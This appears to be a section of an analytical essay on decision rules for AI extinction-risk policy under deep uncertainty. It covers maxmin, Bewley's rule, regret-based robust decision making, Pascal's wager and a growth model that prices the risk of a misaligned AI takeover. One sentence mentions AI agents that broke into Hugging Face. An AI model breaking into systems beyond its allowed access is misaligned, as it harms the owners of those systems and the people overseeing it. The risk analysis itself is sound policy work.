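Gilboa and Schmeidler offered the rule to explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urns. They proved that people follow it if they meet a weakened version of Savage's conditions and also dislike uncertainty, in the sense that someone indifferent between two bets likes tossing a coin to choose between them at least as much as taking either one. With the unknown urn, for example, she might prefer Raiffa's coin toss because it guarantees an even chance of winning.

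Bewley proposed a different rule in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986). A person keeps to the status quo unless a change has a higher expected value at every probability in her range. The $1 billion measure fails this test because it loses money at 0.01%, while the $0.05 billion measure passes. But if the government had already adopted the $1 billion measure, it should keep it under the rule, because dropping it would cost $99 billion on average if the probability were 10%. Two governments with the same evidence and values could therefore both obey the rule while following opposite policies for decades.

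Bewley assumes that people favour the status quo. He calls this an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and thinks it may explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Under his rule, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is above the highest the other gives it.

He also admits that it isn't obvious what the status quo is. In his account, people who reject a new option carry on with their previous plans. AI companies plan to build more capable systems, so a restriction would be the change that has to pass the test. Someone who thinks of the status quo as a world without superintelligent AI would instead require the companies to show that building it was better at every credible probability.

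Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which starts from the options instead of the probabilities. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how analysts use computers to test each strategy against a very large number of plausible futures. They look for the conditions in which it does badly, and then for a strategy that holds up better. One way to compare strategies is by regret, which *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course slides, defines as the gap between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. The regrets in the example, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

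| If the probability is | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from the $1 billion measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 99 | 0 |

The measure is the robust choice because the government can regret it by at most $0.9 billion. An official who wanted to minimize her largest possible regret would pay up to about $50 billion for it. Under maxmin, she would pay up to $100 billion, and under Bewley's rule, only up to $0.1 billion if the measure isn't already in place.

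These limits depend heavily on the range of estimates considered credible. If the highest credible estimate were 1%, the maxmin limit would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% counted as credible, it would rise to about $1 trillion. Officials who can't agree on a probability may find it just as hard to agree on which estimates to exclude.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water supply, energy and coastal protection among the areas where RAND researchers use the method. A water planner can calculate how full a reservoir would be for any amount of rain, even though she doesn't know how much will fall in 2060. Nobody can calculate what a given AI law would do in a given future, so its regrets would be guesses.

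### Measures that might make things worse

So far, this section has considered only measures that reduce the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. Suppose a restriction costs nothing, but its effect could be anything from cutting the risk by 10% to raising it by 5%.

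Under maxmin, the government should now reject the restriction, even though it is free, because it raises the worst expected loss from $1,000 billion to $1,050 billion. Under Bewley's rule, the government should keep its current policy, whether or not that includes the restriction. An official who minimizes her largest regret would still adopt the restriction, since her regret could reach $50 billion if she adopts it and $100 billion if she rejects it.

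The calculation is simpler for an official who is willing to use single probabilities. If she thinks the restriction has a probability *q* of raising the risk by 5%, and otherwise expects it to cut the risk by 10%, she expects an average cut of 10% − 15% × *q*. The restriction therefore lowers the risk on average if *q* is less than two-thirds, regardless of *p*, the probability of the disaster. A better estimate of *p* would show how much was at stake, but not whether to adopt the restriction. So if Narayanan and Kapoor can show that restrictions backfire, they don't also need to show that the probability of extinction is unknowable.

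Their call for policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible resembles Bewley's rule but is stricter. If *p* is close to zero, so is *rpL*, and a measure's other benefits must justify its cost. Better computer security at AI companies might pass, because it also stops ordinary thieves. A measure that only prevented extinction would fail, however little it cost.

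Carpenter and colleagues summarize a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He argues that regulators have to allow for Knightian uncertainty because it persists and they can't eliminate it. He sees the appeal of guarding against the worst case, but warns against it where doing so would be very expensive, give up large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Restrictions on AI could do all three. The worst case on a regulator's list also may not be the worst one possible, because there may be disasters that nobody has imagined.

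### Big bang, low bar

Price thinks people need a slogan about risk as memorable as "correlation is not causation". He suggests "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This follows from the break-even formula, since a larger *L* lowers the threshold.

The two sides of an argument about safety can also have different burdens of proof. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He therefore criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that people who want to set such a risk aside need to be extremely sure, and that the journal's editors didn't have the expertise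 for that.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times as high, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a flight lasts a few hours and the estimate covers most of a century. Exceeding such a low limit is a good reason to examine a danger, but it isn't enough to choose a precaution, because the comparison leaves out what it would cost to reduce the risk and whether anyone knows how.

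Price points out that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and adds that officials often have to act on rough estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours that freezing weather made it too dangerous to fly. A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol. When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died.

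Nobody needed an exact probability to see that postponing the Challenger launch until a warmer day would do little harm compared with losing the crew. The engineers also knew why waiting would help. Slowing AI development would mean giving up much more, and people disagree about whether it would reduce the risk, so the Challenger example is a better argument for listening to worried experts than for any particular delay in AI development.

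*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to argue for caution about AI with as few assumptions as possible. It says that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. It concludes that these two claims are enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

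The 1% here is the chance that superintelligent AI is built, not the chance that it causes extinction. If it had a 10% chance of killing everyone once built, the combined risk would be 0.1%, the break-even point for the $1 billion measure. Research is cheap enough to be justified at that level of risk, but many precautions are not.

One commenter objected that governments and companies already take the risk seriously, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. Both objections imply that more money would make less difference, so they would lower *r* even if the 1% were right. The second is too strong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face gave researchers something real to study. But the post's author replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to judge, so the argument has no estimate of *r*.

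One commenter thought the chance of superintelligence in any one decade was far below 1%. Another started from a 25% chance within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5% a decade, and divided by five to be cautious. He thought even the resulting 0.5% was worth worrying about.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because believers stand to gain an infinite reward. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about extinction. If the loss includes everyone who might ever have been born, *L* is so large that the break-even probability is practically zero, and preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority. They warn against basing drastic policy on this reasoning when nothing solid supports the probability.

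Price considers a similar objection, that a big enough imagined disaster could be used to forbid almost anything. He calls it reasonable but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This answers only half of the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has justified the probabilities, not that they are tiny. Someone who invents a disaster can claim a 10% chance of it as easily as one in a billion. Price accepts that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which brings back the question of what AI experts know about extinction.

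Counting only people now alive, and putting a finite value on their lives, can justify some spending to prevent extinction. Suppose society values each of the 8.3 billion people alive at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use. A $1 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction by 1% would break even if that risk were about 0.0012%, or one in 83,000. The superforecasters' estimate is about 300 times higher. A sceptic can still doubt that $1 billion would cut the risk by 1%. And if extinction counted as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance that the programme backfired would be infinitely bad too.

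### How much risk for how much growth

Avoiding AI would also mean giving up its benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a planner who cared about human welfare would accept for faster growth. In their model, if people stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. If AI takes over the economy and its goals match people's, consumption grows by 30% a year. If its goals don't match, everyone dies immediately.

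Let *W*₀ be total welfare when people stay in charge and *W*₁ be total welfare after a successful takeover. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *p*)*W*₁ = *W*₀, so the highest risk *p* she will accept is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁. She discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

Her answer depends mostly on risk aversion, a number that determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which gives a maximum acceptable risk of 0.28%. The last column of the table shows a recalculation with one of their assumptions changed.

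| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk | If people now consume 50 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certain extinction | anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive. Judging from their results, Growiec and Prettner seem to have set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the maximum welfare that wealth could give them, so faster growth could add almost nothing. At 50 times the minimum, a figure chosen only for illustration, the planner accepts about thirty times as much risk.

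Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but this other assumption also matters a great deal. A planner who put the risk from a takeover at 1% would refuse that risk on their preferred figures and accept it on the recalculated ones, even though her views on AI had not changed.

They also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be right, but this figure supports it less than it seems to. The planner's economy grows by 30% a year, so the sacrifice sets her back only about seven years. The calculation also assumes that the sacrifice eliminates the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

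### Reporting a number with its basis

Two forecasts of 3% can call for different decisions if one comes from thousands of cases and the other from a hunch. Jeffrey Friedman, who led the study of how much precision helps forecasters, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest describing confidence in an estimate along three dimensions:

- how reliable the evidence is
- how widely reasonable people disagree
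- how much new information might change the estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two. The third helps an official decide whether to wait. If a study due next year could move an estimate from 3% to 0.1%, she might put off an expensive measure until it came out. For AI, the XPT's follow-up study suggests that waiting until 2030 for a better probability wouldn't help her much.

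The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, rates likelihood and confidence separately. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. It rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Its scientists can therefore call an outcome unlikely and add that they have little confidence in that judgment.

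The likelihood terms are too coarse for rare catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.38% and one in a million, but the $1 billion measure is worth taking at 0.38% and not at one in a million. It would be better to keep the numbers and borrow only the confidence scale. An astronomer could report, with high confidence, a one in 11,000 chance a year that an asteroid more than 140 metres wide hits the Earth. The XPT's organisers could report their two groups' medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, with very low confidence, because there are no past cases and the groups disagree. Valentine worried that people would quote a researcher's number without the explanation, but "very low confidence" is short enough to include with the number, even in a headline.
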